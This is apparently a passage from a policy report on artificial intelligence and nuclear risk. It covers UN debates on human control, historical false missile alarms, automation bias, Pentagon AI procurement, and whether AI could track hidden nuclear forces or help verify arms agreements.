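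Russia's objections were more fundamental. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its representative called the initiative premature because countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment could be interpreted in many ways. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

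The point about definitions is fair, and Switzerland partly shared it, though it voted for the resolution. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records Switzerland's view that the text neglected what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. Switzerland also thought that one paragraph confused general computer faults with weaknesses specific to AI. But lack of agreement on a term is also a reason to start discussing it, as the resolution called for.

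The abstaining states' reasons are harder to establish. RSIS describes China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan argued that the resolution overlooked dangers from AI outside nuclear command systems. It also argued that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and disclose information about them. India explained several of its other nuclear votes to the committee but did not mention this one.

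Some supporters thought the text too weak. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made it much less ambitious to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

The resolution has led to little so far. The national statements of 2026 partly meet its call for published policies, but they do not describe how any government puts human control into practice. The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. In September Kimball wrote that the nuclear-weapon states had still not held sustained talks on how to apply the principle. It is unclear whether the General Assembly has voted on a new text at its 2026 session.

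In early December 2026, the 75 countries that had ratified a treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). They made the appeal at the end of a conference at the United Nations in New York. The nuclear powers did not attend.

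## False warnings and shorter decision times

Governments that promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons rely on people to notice when a machine is wrong. American missile-warning crews had to do this several times in 1979 and 1980, when their computers falsely reported Soviet attacks. Congress investigated, and its reports are still some of the best evidence on how people behave when a warning system fails.

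### The alarms at Cheyenne Mountain

The false reports came from the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979 its computers showed a mass missile attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews beneath the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing mentally to launch.

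The attack was a simulation. Somebody had accidentally fed a test scenario into the computers used for real warnings, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

Another false warning occurred in June 1980, for a different reason. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated it for the Senate Armed Services Committee, on which both sat, and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display went blank, then showed land-based missiles, and after that displays at the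 Pentagon's command centre began to show submarine-launched missiles too.

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts were receiving. On 6 June, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

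Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

They could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent data straight to each command post as well as through NORAD.

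Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war, because people had recognized that the electronics were wrong. But GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and it told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Both judgements are defensible. Launching nuclear weapons would have taken many more steps, and the alarms never led to the level of conference that brings in the president. But the military did react, and an opponent might have noticed. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the alert procedure was already under way.

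Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided the data were wrong. A crew busy looking for a computer fault might dismiss the first true report.

After a 46-cent chip failed, NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added checks on outgoing warnings and installed a display of what it was sending. It also opened a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system. The defence secretary still told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert, but expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

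Hart and Goldwater complained that the military bought warning computers under the same slow rules as payroll computers, and they wanted an exemption. But GAO found no connection between those rules and the false alarms, which it blamed on poor procedures and too few software checks. The faster purchasing that Hegseth now wants would not have prevented either problem.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

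The Soviet Union published no comparable investigation of its best-known false alarm. The usual account relies heavily on later interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer. A new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he distrusted the new system, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

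Podvig (2025), who studies Russian nuclear forces, treats this as one of the two most prominent Soviet and Russian warning incidents. The other came in January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket. He argues that accidents like these can be understood only by looking at how a country organises its nuclear forces, including who receives a warning and what that person can order.

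Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data, which is the best argument for a human check. But he doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles, too few for a plausible first strike. The test data behind the 1979 false alarm at NORAD were designed to simulate a mass raid. If Petrov's screen had shown hundreds of missiles, he would have had one less reason to doubt the warning.

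The time available also limits what a person like Petrov can do. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) argues that there are so few minutes that assessment and decision have to be "almost automatic". The warning system then has to be extraordinarily reliable, because there may be no time to recognise an error, let alone correct it.

These cases probably make human judgement look better than it is. Everyone who studies them knows that the alarms were false and that no war followed. If a crew's error had started a war, there might have been no inquiry into it.

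### An invented example: how often an alarm is real

Even very good sensors can produce alarms that are almost always false. Suppose Southland's warning system checks for an attack once an hour, and the chance that Northland attacks in any given hour is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one in every 10,000 hours, or about once every 14 months.

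The chance that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability:

chance that an alarm is real = (chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of no attack × false-alarm rate)

For Southland, the chance that a warning is real is about 1 per cent. In 100 million hours there would be 100 attacks, and the system would report 99 of them, but it would also give about 10,000 false alarms.

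| Southland's system | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors whose shared software makes the second repeat one in ten of the first's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

Cutting false alarms by nine tenths still leaves ten out of eleven alarms false. Adding an independent sensor helps far more, because both sensors would have to give a false alarm in the same hour to produce a false warning. This is why warning systems combine infrared satellites with radar.

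Shared software can remove most of that benefit even if the sensors themselves are unchanged. Suppose Southland sends its satellite and radar data to a single AI program. The program has learned that radar tracks usually follow a satellite report, so after a false satellite report it sometimes mistakes radar noise for a missile. The president is then correctly told that two different sensors agree, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack than she thinks.

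Confirming a satellite warning with radar also takes time, because the missile has to come into the radar's view, which happens minutes after the satellite detects it. A country that acts on the satellite warning alone gains those minutes but is much more likely to respond to a false alarm.

The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If relations between the two countries worsen until the chance of attack is one in a thousand an hour, an alarm from the single sensor is real about 91 per cent of the time. A program that displays "91 per cent likely" therefore relies on an assumption about how likely Northland was to attack before the alarm, even if its designers didn't intend it to. If the program assumes a crisis when the chance of attack is still one in a million an hour, it will show 91 per cent for an alarm that has a 1 per cent chance of being real.

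AI could improve several of these figures. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect from a sensor's readings that it may be broken. This last kind of check might have caught the 1980 fault if it had covered the messages as well as the sensors.

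### CNA's study for the State Department

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough public American study of its subject. CNA did the study for the State Department's arms control bureau, but the opinions in it are CNA's, not the department's. CNA did much of the research in late 2021 and early 2022, before AI chatbots came into wide use.

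The bureau wanted to know how the United States, Russia and China were already using AI in nuclear operations, how their AI-equipped forces might interact in a crisis around 2035, and what the US government could do to reduce the dangers and gain any benefits.

McDonnell and colleagues used published sources in English, Russian and Chinese to build a table of known and suspected uses of AI, and gave most entries a probability. From this table they drew up an imagined set of nuclear forces for 2035, using high estimates of their size and leaving out uses of AI that seemed technically infeasible. They then held two day-long workshops, where officials and outside experts worked through a loosely defined war scenario and suggested how AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear use.

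The table shows how little outsiders knew about each country's use of AI for early warning. The United States had long used older forms of automation to combine data from warning sensors, but it was unclear whether it had moved beyond them. Russia was "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent) trying to add AI to its warning radars. The team put the chance that China was pursuing AI for early warning at roughly even.

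#### A broad definition of risk

McDonnell and colleagues count three outcomes as nuclear risks. The first is accidental or unauthorised use. The second is a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, whether based on a mistake or on a sober judgement that the alternatives are worse. The third is "mission failure", in which an ordered nuclear attack does not work.

The study counts a failed nuclear attack as a risk, arguing that the intended victim would learn that its enemy was willing to destroy it and would then have a strong reason to strike before the enemy tried again. A government also wants its deterrent threats to be credible. But under this definition, AI that makes a nuclear strike more likely to succeed can reduce one nuclear risk while making the strike itself more tempting. A claim in the study that AI lowers risk therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI makes nuclear use less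 likely.

#### How AI could raise the risk

The study describes ten dangers. In this table, the first five come from the technology, the next four from the people using it, and the last from leaders' beliefs about military power.

| Danger | How it could lead to nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Faulty systems | A warning program loses contact with some sensors and reports a likely attack. |
| Interactions between systems | One program exaggerates routine movements of nuclear forces, and another passes the result to leaders as a warning. |
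| Unsuitable training data | A program trained on peacetime data recommends a nuclear reply to a cyber attack that, in the middle of a major war, was a step towards restraint. |
| The wrong tool for the task | Officials use AI for a problem too complex or vague for it to solve. |
| Enemy interference | An opponent corrupts the data that a warning program learns from. |
| Too much or too little trust | A leader relies on a program's comparison of military options, although it lacks the experience and creativity to judge them well. |
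| Unskilled use | A leader asks whether an attack is "likely". The program answers yes at just over 50 per cent, and the leader takes this to mean something close to certainty. |
| Loss of human skill | Staff who have relied on AI for years can no longer collect and analyse the information themselves. |
| Less time to decide | A leader hears of an attack on one nuclear base, assumes the worst and retaliates before learning whether the attack is any wider. |
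| Uncertainty about military power | A leader wrongly believes that AI has made the country's nuclear forces superior, and attacks. |

#### How AI could lower the risk

McDonnell and colleagues see four areas in which AI could help. It could make weapons safer by finding defective parts, modelling what happens to a warhead in an accident, and controlling access to storage sites. It could help nuclear forces survive an attack, for instance by detecting intruders in command networks or rerouting messages after an enemy destroys a satellite. It could give leaders more time to decide. And it could help calm a crisis, by warning that the other side might mistake a planned exercise for an attack or by giving advice that favours restraint.

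Most of these benefits depend on avoiding the dangers in the table. For example, a program that controls access to warheads improves security only if it does not let in unauthorized people.

Five other uses of AI could raise or lower the risk: maintenance, conventional forces, nuclear forces, planning and decision support, and missile defence. Better missile defence could raise it, because a leader who expects to stop the enemy's retaliation has less reason to refrain from attacking. Even a defence that does not work can have this effect if the leader believes it works.

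#### Recommendations

The study proposes three sets of measures, each broader than the one before:

- For nuclear operations, the US government should manage AI risks within its own forces, consult allies and competitors, and seek agreements among nuclear powers.
- For military AI in general, nuclear officials should work with the rest of the armed forces, since many of the problems are the same.
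- For AI as a whole, the government should fund basic research with companies, universities and other countries, particularly on human trust and on how AI systems affect one another.

McDonnell and colleagues declined, with good reason, to say whether AI would make nuclear war more or less likely overall. Earlier researchers tried to classify technologies as favouring attack or defence, and failed because so much depended on how the technologies were used. Barbed wire, for example, protects a defender but also helps an attacker hold captured ground.

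The study is therefore best read as a list of things to check. It shows how each danger could arise, but the workshops produced hypotheses without testing them on warning crews or real software. The State Department does not appear to have published a response. Some later American policy, including the Biden–Xi statement, fits the study's advice to seek agreements among nuclear powers, but there is no public evidence that the advice led to it.

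### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, is the most direct threat to the human safeguards that worked in 1980. It can lead a crew to act on a false alarm or to miss an attack because the program shows nothing unusual.

The habit of accepting a program's answers without checking them is hard to break because it usually saves effort. If a program is right 999 times out of 1,000, an officer who checks every answer will almost always find it correct. Over the years, the officer checks less and gets worse at checking.

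The crews of 1980 showed little sign of automation bias, but they had a lot of practice judging doubtful data. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every five days. They held another 1,544 routine conferences, because a sensor sensitive enough to catch every missile launch also picks up other sources of heat. A much better AI system would give crews fewer doubtful cases to practise on and more reason to trust it.

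The errors of 1980 were also crude. The reported number of missiles changed erratically, and each command post saw a different attack. An AI program that combines all the data could make a mistake and still send every command post the same plausible picture. Shanahan worries that an error in one model could spread through connected systems without anyone noticing. An officer who compared several displays might then find that they agreed because they all contained the same error.

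Distrusting warnings is also dangerous. In the invented example with one sensor, a crew that dismissed every alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time but would miss every attack. Scepticism helps only if officers can get information from outside the software, as the Southland president could by telephoning a radar crew.

After June 1980, the Air Force changed its instructions to the duty officer at Strategic Air Command. He had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under the new instructions, he in most conditions first had to compare NORAD's report with data straight from the sensors. An AI warning system could keep a similar direct feed of sensor data, with a crew trained to read it. This would take money and some time, and would seem unnecessary in most years.

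### Strategic Command and the Defense Innovation Unit

US Strategic Command has stressed speed as well as human authority. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". A year later, his successor called AI integral to the command's work, so some of that plan was evidently in place by then.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, asked companies to propose AI that could identify missile and space threats. Its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, describes software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports into one constantly updated picture, and look for patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

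The results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Some would go to human operators as displays, and others directly to machines to drive automated command and control. Each alert would carry a confidence score, and the system would have to be able to run with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or automatically.

The project described in Peck (2026), *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, is for missile defence, where the case for speed is strong. Interceptors are scarce, and operators have little time to decide which incoming missiles to shoot at. Firing an interceptor at a false target wastes it but is unlikely to start a nuclear war.

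The notice does not mention nuclear command, but a picture of missile threats good enough for missile defence would also help the people who warn the president. Shanahan worries about this kind of indirect influence.

DIU wants the software to show its reasoning and where its data came from, which would help an officer notice that two reports share a source. Companies must give the government enough documentation to evaluate their models. The notice sets numerical limits for delay and data volume, but none for false alarms or missed missiles. Proof of better accuracy counts in a company's favour but is not required. Companies that reach the next stage will receive more detailed instructions, which may include limits for these errors.

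Another listed advantage is the ability to keep retraining the software while it is in use. This would help it recognise new missiles, but the version on duty might then behave differently from the one officials tested.

### More time or faster action

Officials hope that AI will give leaders more time to think. A missile from Russia or China takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Staff have to identify the attack and brief the president, and once forces receive an order they need another 5 to 15 minutes to carry it out. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up these steps and leave the president more time to decide.

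AI may save leaders more time before a missile is launched than in the last half-hour before impact. At the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, at least 36 hours passed after an American aircraft photographed Soviet forces in Cuba before analysts alerted senior officials. A program that found the missiles in an hour would have given President Kennedy almost a day and a half more. But early signs are ambiguous, and a program that mistakes routine movements for preparations for an attack could itself start a crisis.

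The opposite fear is that armed forces will use the saved time to act faster. Suppose Southland needs 5 minutes to assess an attack and 10 to carry out an order. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, its president has 15 minutes to decide. AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes and the execution to 4, giving her 24 minutes. Northland's generals see that Southland can respond more quickly and worry that their own forces are vulnerable, so they deploy missiles that arrive in 20 minutes. Southland's president now has 14 minutes, one fewer than she had originally, and she relies on AI to have that much time.

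McDonnell and colleagues call this a downward spiral. The shift from bombers to missiles is a precedent. It cut American leaders' warning time from several hours to about 20 minutes, by one historian's estimate. The United States turned to automation largely to cope with the shorter warning.

Faster execution also leaves less time to stop a mistaken order. If an order takes four minutes to carry out instead of ten, the president has six more minutes to decide, but there are six fewer minutes in which someone could discover the mistake and cancel the order. This is probably worthwhile if she uses the extra time to check the warning, but not if she uses it to choose targets.

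The public record supports the fear more than the hope. Cotton spoke of accelerating decisions, and DIU wants information fast enough "to drive operational decisions". For conventional war, the US military is working on an AI tool that would give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). This doesn't prove that a president would have less time in a nuclear crisis, since faster staff work could leave more time for the decision. But no nuclear power has publicly promised to reserve the time saved for deliberation.

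A government could change its plans to require confirmation from a second, independent sensor before any launch, or to abandon prompt retaliation, as Kimball proposes. How much a few extra minutes matter depends on those plans. A president whose submarines will survive an attack can wait to see whether explosions confirm the warning.

The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, an officer on President Carter's national security staff, with a report of a submarine missile off Oregon. The alarm was false, but it left him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

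In the autumn of 1979 Odom objected to a new option in the American war plan for launching missiles while under attack. According to National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were the target, and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". AI might eventually resolve the first objection by making warnings more accurate, but it would not resolve the second, because the Soviet missiles would already have left.

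## Finding and destroying an opponent's nuclear forces

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by helping one country find another's hidden nuclear weapons. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive a first strike mainly because the attacker does not know where they are. If software could find them, a country might lose its second-strike capability even while all its missiles were intact.

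### How the search would work

No single sensor can follow a missile truck all day. Satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and other satellites pick up radio signals. Navies listen for submarines with underwater microphones. These sensors produce far more data than analysts can review. An AI program could match a truck in a morning photograph with a radar echo an hour later and a subsequent burst of radio traffic, then predict where the truck will stop.

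Missile crews leave traces too. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, an NTI study funded by private donors. They argue that secrecy protects nuclear forces less than it used to, because phones and other devices constantly give off data about the people who carry them. On New Year's Day 2023, a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers, and the Russian government said their mobile phones had revealed their position.

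The attacker also has to hit a mobile launcher before it drives away. Suppose one of Southland's launchers can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and each of Northland's warheads destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. If the warheads land ten minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, and Northland needs seven warheads to cover the whole area. If the delay is five minutes, one warhead is enough.

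*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a more realistic model that RAND researchers built. If the missiles flew for ten minutes, covering one launcher took three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby were enough. Even conventional weapons might work from very close range, and a threat to use those is much easier to believe.

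AI could also help against the weapons that survive. Suppose Southland's 100 missiles are split equally among five submarines, and only one submarine escapes. With the same reliability and accuracy as before, its 20 missiles would destroy about 13 targets. If AI helps Northland's missile defence tell warheads from decoys, and only 30 per cent of the missiles get through instead of 90, they would destroy about four. A cyberattack that delayed the launch order could reduce the number further.

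President Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome, his planned missile defence, would have a success rate "very close to 100 percent". Shaw and colleagues call this an extraordinary claim about a system that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### From better tracking to war

The argument that tracking makes war more likely has four steps:

1. AI makes it possible to find nuclear forces that were previously hidden.
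2. The country that owns those forces believes this.
3. It responds by dispersing its weapons, building more of them, letting more people launch them or planning to launch earlier.
4. These responses make nuclear war more likely.

Each response is a sensible way to protect a deterrent, but each has a cost.

| Response | How it protects the country | How it adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing weapons | The attacker has more places to search. | Trucks leaving their bases in a crisis may look like preparations for an attack. |
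| Building more weapons | Some are likely to survive. | The rival builds more too. |
| Delegating authority | Officers can retaliate if the leaders are dead. | More people can start a nuclear war. |
| Launching earlier | The missiles leave before the attacker can hit them. | A false alarm is more likely to lead to a launch. |

*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points out a further problem with dispersal. An opponent that cannot follow mobile missiles in the field may still be able to see them preparing to leave their bases. If it thinks war is coming, it has a reason to attack before they leave.

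Governments have long wanted this ability. In the late 1980s an American research project tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. By 2018 the US military was studying whether machine learning could spot signs that North Korea was about to launch a missile. Russia and China worry that a system built to find North Korea's few launchers could later find theirs.

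Russia's behaviour gives some support to the idea that countries change their nuclear forces when they fear those forces can be tracked. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large Soviet missiles in silos. It later invested in a new large silo missile, the Sarmat, which would probably be useful only if launched while an attack was under way. Geist and Lohn attribute the change partly to fear that the United States could find the mobile missiles. They also describe Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to reach the American coast by itself, as a response to American targeting and missile defences. Russia had several motives, so it is hard to say how much of this it would have done without the fear of tracking.

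*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the American Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), predicted an arms race for the same reason. A country can offset an opponent's better tracking by building more missiles, and the United States, China and Russia were all spending much more on finding mobile missiles.

#### Why belief matters

Submarine-tracking software can lead to war even if it doesn't work, because Southland's admirals may launch early out of a mistaken fear for their submarines. Northland could tell them that the software doesn't work, but it would say the same if the software did work. Publishing the test results might persuade them, but would also show them which of their hiding methods fail.

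A false belief on Northland's side is at least as dangerous. Its leaders might attack because they wrongly think they can destroy all of their opponent's nuclear forces. Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works, probably because it makes false beliefs on both sides more likely.

Mistakes about military strength were common in the Cold War, even though the weapons were much easier to count than software is. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers than the United States, and then that it had more missiles. Both beliefs were false, but according to AI Frontiers they contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

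### An invented example: five submarines

Suppose Northland hunts each of Southland's five submarines separately and has a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance that it destroys all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. If better software raises the chance for each submarine to 90 per cent, the chance of destroying all five rises to 59 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the five hunts are independent, so that finding one submarine makes it no easier to find the next. That is reasonable if Northland finds submarines by luck, for example because of a noisy pump or a careless captain, but not if it discovers a new way to detect them. Southland's submarines probably have the same design and sail in the same waters, so a method that reveals one is likely to reveal them all.

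| How Northland finds the submarines | Risk to each submarine | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate hunts | 50% | 3% |
| Five separate hunts with better software | 90% | 59% |
| One new method that has an even chance of working, and reveals either all five or none | 50% | 50% |

The risk to each submarine is the same in the first and last rows, but Southland is about 16 times as likely to lose its whole fleet in the last. Building five more submarines would cut the chance of total loss to about 0.1 per cent if the hunts were independent, but would make no difference against the new method. Southland would do better to put some of its missiles on trucks, because Northland would have to find those in a different way.

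Northland has the reverse problem. If it relies on one method and Southland has secretly learned to defeat that method, all five submarines survive.

### RAND's workshops

RAND held three workshops on AI and nuclear war in May and June 2017, and Geist and Lohn published the results in 2018. RAND paid for the work with gifts from its supporters and income from its operations, so this was not a commissioned study, but officials from the Army, the defence secretary's office and the State Department's arms control bureau attended the last workshop.

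The 16 participants in the first workshop imagined how the world might look by 2040, including a China with as many nuclear weapons as the United States and Russia. They generally agreed that advanced AI would make a future confrontation less stable. They also thought that every destabilising technology would have a stabilising one to counter it.

At the second workshop, 19 people split into groups to discuss whether AI could track an opponent's nuclear forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to make fakes realistic enough to fool another. The group thought machine learning would remain easy to deceive and that countries would exploit this to hide their launchers.

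The 15 participants in the third workshop discussed how to stop an opponent from tracking American forces. They suggested attacking its sensors and communications instead of its AI. That might work in a war, but in a crisis the opponent could take it for the start of a larger attack.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought poor data and good decoys would keep AI from finding the missiles even by 2040. "Alarmists" feared that even a system that barely worked would frighten opponents into attacking first or building more weapons. "Subversionists" thought the outcome depended on who could fool the AI. A country that trusts its ability to fool an opponent's AI may feel safe again, but may be more willing to attack if it thinks it can fool the opponent's warning system.

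About 50 people took part in the workshops, which were held more than five years before ChatGPT's release. The workshops are useful as a record of how specialists disagreed, but they did not test whether AI could find a missile.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Governments have published little about tracking nuclear forces, and even the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment does not discuss AI's role in it. Two recent wars provide more concrete evidence.

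On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine used cheap conventional weapons against part of a nuclear force, which fits RAND's finding that weapons fired from close by need much less power. But the bombers were at known bases, so the attack provides little evidence about whether anyone could find a missile truck in a forest.

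The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is a better test of the search for hidden weapons. American and Israeli forces used AI to sort through huge numbers of possible targets, and the Americans struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks. AI Frontiers describes what followed as a game of cat and mouse, in which Iranians tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. After an attack, each side had to work out whether it had destroyed the target or needed to try again.

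The hunt went on for months, with American drones circling over Iran. An attacker trying to disarm Russia or China would have only minutes, and it could not fly drones over their territory in peacetime. Each missile it missed might destroy a city. The hunt in Iran suggests that AI can make the search much faster but still leave it far from complete.

Another possibility is that AI will speed up the science behind the sensors. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by OpenAI employees, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, the technology for finding it would have passed the level otherwise expected 50 years after its retirement.

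Pruet and colleagues present this scenario as a thought experiment and don't predict when it could happen. An AI company also has an interest in describing AI as powerful. But navies should worry about new kinds of sensors, as the scenario suggests, because one could threaten a whole fleet at once.

### Why a disarming strike would still be hard

Fetter and Sankaran make the most detailed case for doubt. They start with the physical limits on using radar satellites to find submarines from the waves they make on the surface, which some people claim is possible. A fast submarine at shallow depth raises the water by 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if it were already pointed at the right place. When the satellite scans a wide area, its images are about ten times less sharp. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, makes no detectable waves.

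Better software cannot find a signal that the sensor never recorded, which is a strong objection to the idea that AI will make the oceans transparent by analysing existing data. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's scenario, in which AI helps scientists discover something else to measure.

Clouds and darkness hide land from satellite cameras about 70 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible from space at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

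Radar solves that problem. It used to be far too expensive, but cost is now a much weaker obstacle. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a set of 21 military radar satellites that would have cost at least $33 billion to develop and build. They could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each, although each covers about a hundredth as much ground. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface continuously. At those prices, a thousand would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, not including launch.

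Once satellites can see every lorry, the attacker has to work out which ones carry missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary lorry. Suppose Southland hides 50 such launchers among 200,000 similar lorries, and Northland's program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags one ordinary lorry in a thousand. The program will pick out about 250 vehicles, 200 of them harmless, and will still have a 39 per cent chance of missing at least one launcher.

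AI can also help a country hide its nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic, with hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every real one. Researchers have also fooled image-recognition programs with changes too small for people to notice, sometimes without access to the program. Much of that research is a decade old, but AI Frontiers still described such manipulation as a serious technical problem in 2026.

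The attacker may not find out about these tricks until it is too late. Southland has no reason to show its best decoys in peacetime, so Northland cannot train its software on them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and accidentally confused the American Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked properly. Northland would have no time to make such changes during a first strike.

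According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would also have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines within minutes and destroy the mobile launchers, all in the same attack. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all five of Southland's submarines, Northland would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one.

These objections make a disarming strike on a large nuclear power look reckless, at least with the methods now publicly known, but leaders might still believe one would work. In a US Air Force experiment from 2021 or earlier, a program for recognising missiles did well until the testers changed the viewing angle. It was then right about 25 per cent of the time, but it estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent. Newer systems are surely better at recognising missiles, but a president who saw only the 90 per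 cent estimate would not have known how likely an attack was to fail.

### Using AI to verify agreements

Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) describes a study of AI and arms control released that November by the State Department's International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts. The board concluded that AI could help the United States detect hostile nuclear weapons programmes early and deter them. It was more worried about chemical and biological weapons, which it warned AI would probably make easier to develop.

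Better detection can make the nuclear balance more stable because governments that know little about a rival tend to plan for the worst. If Northland thinks Southland has between 50 and 200 missiles, its generals will ask for enough weapons to deal with 200. If AI can establish from satellite images that Southland has 60, the generals have a weaker case for so many weapons. Better detection also makes it harder to cheat on a treaty, which makes governments more willing to sign one. Fetter and Sankaran agree that better observation could make nuclear forces more predictable and help prevent an arms race.

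Geist and Lohn think this could lead to smaller arsenals, but only under demanding conditions. All the rivals would need equally good intelligence, since a country that could see less than its opponent would feel exposed. They would also need peaceful intentions and good reasons to trust their systems.

A program that can count missiles may also help to target them, but targeting requires more recent information. An inspector can count launchers with week-old photographs, while an attacker needs to know where each launcher was a few minutes ago. It would therefore make sense to welcome AI that counts weapons and worry about AI that tracks them constantly, although a government could use the same satellites for both.

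An agreement could also limit the weapons instead of the software. Geist and Lohn suggest that countries promise not to place weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of an opponent's mobile missiles. Inspectors could check this much more easily than they could check what an AI program can find.

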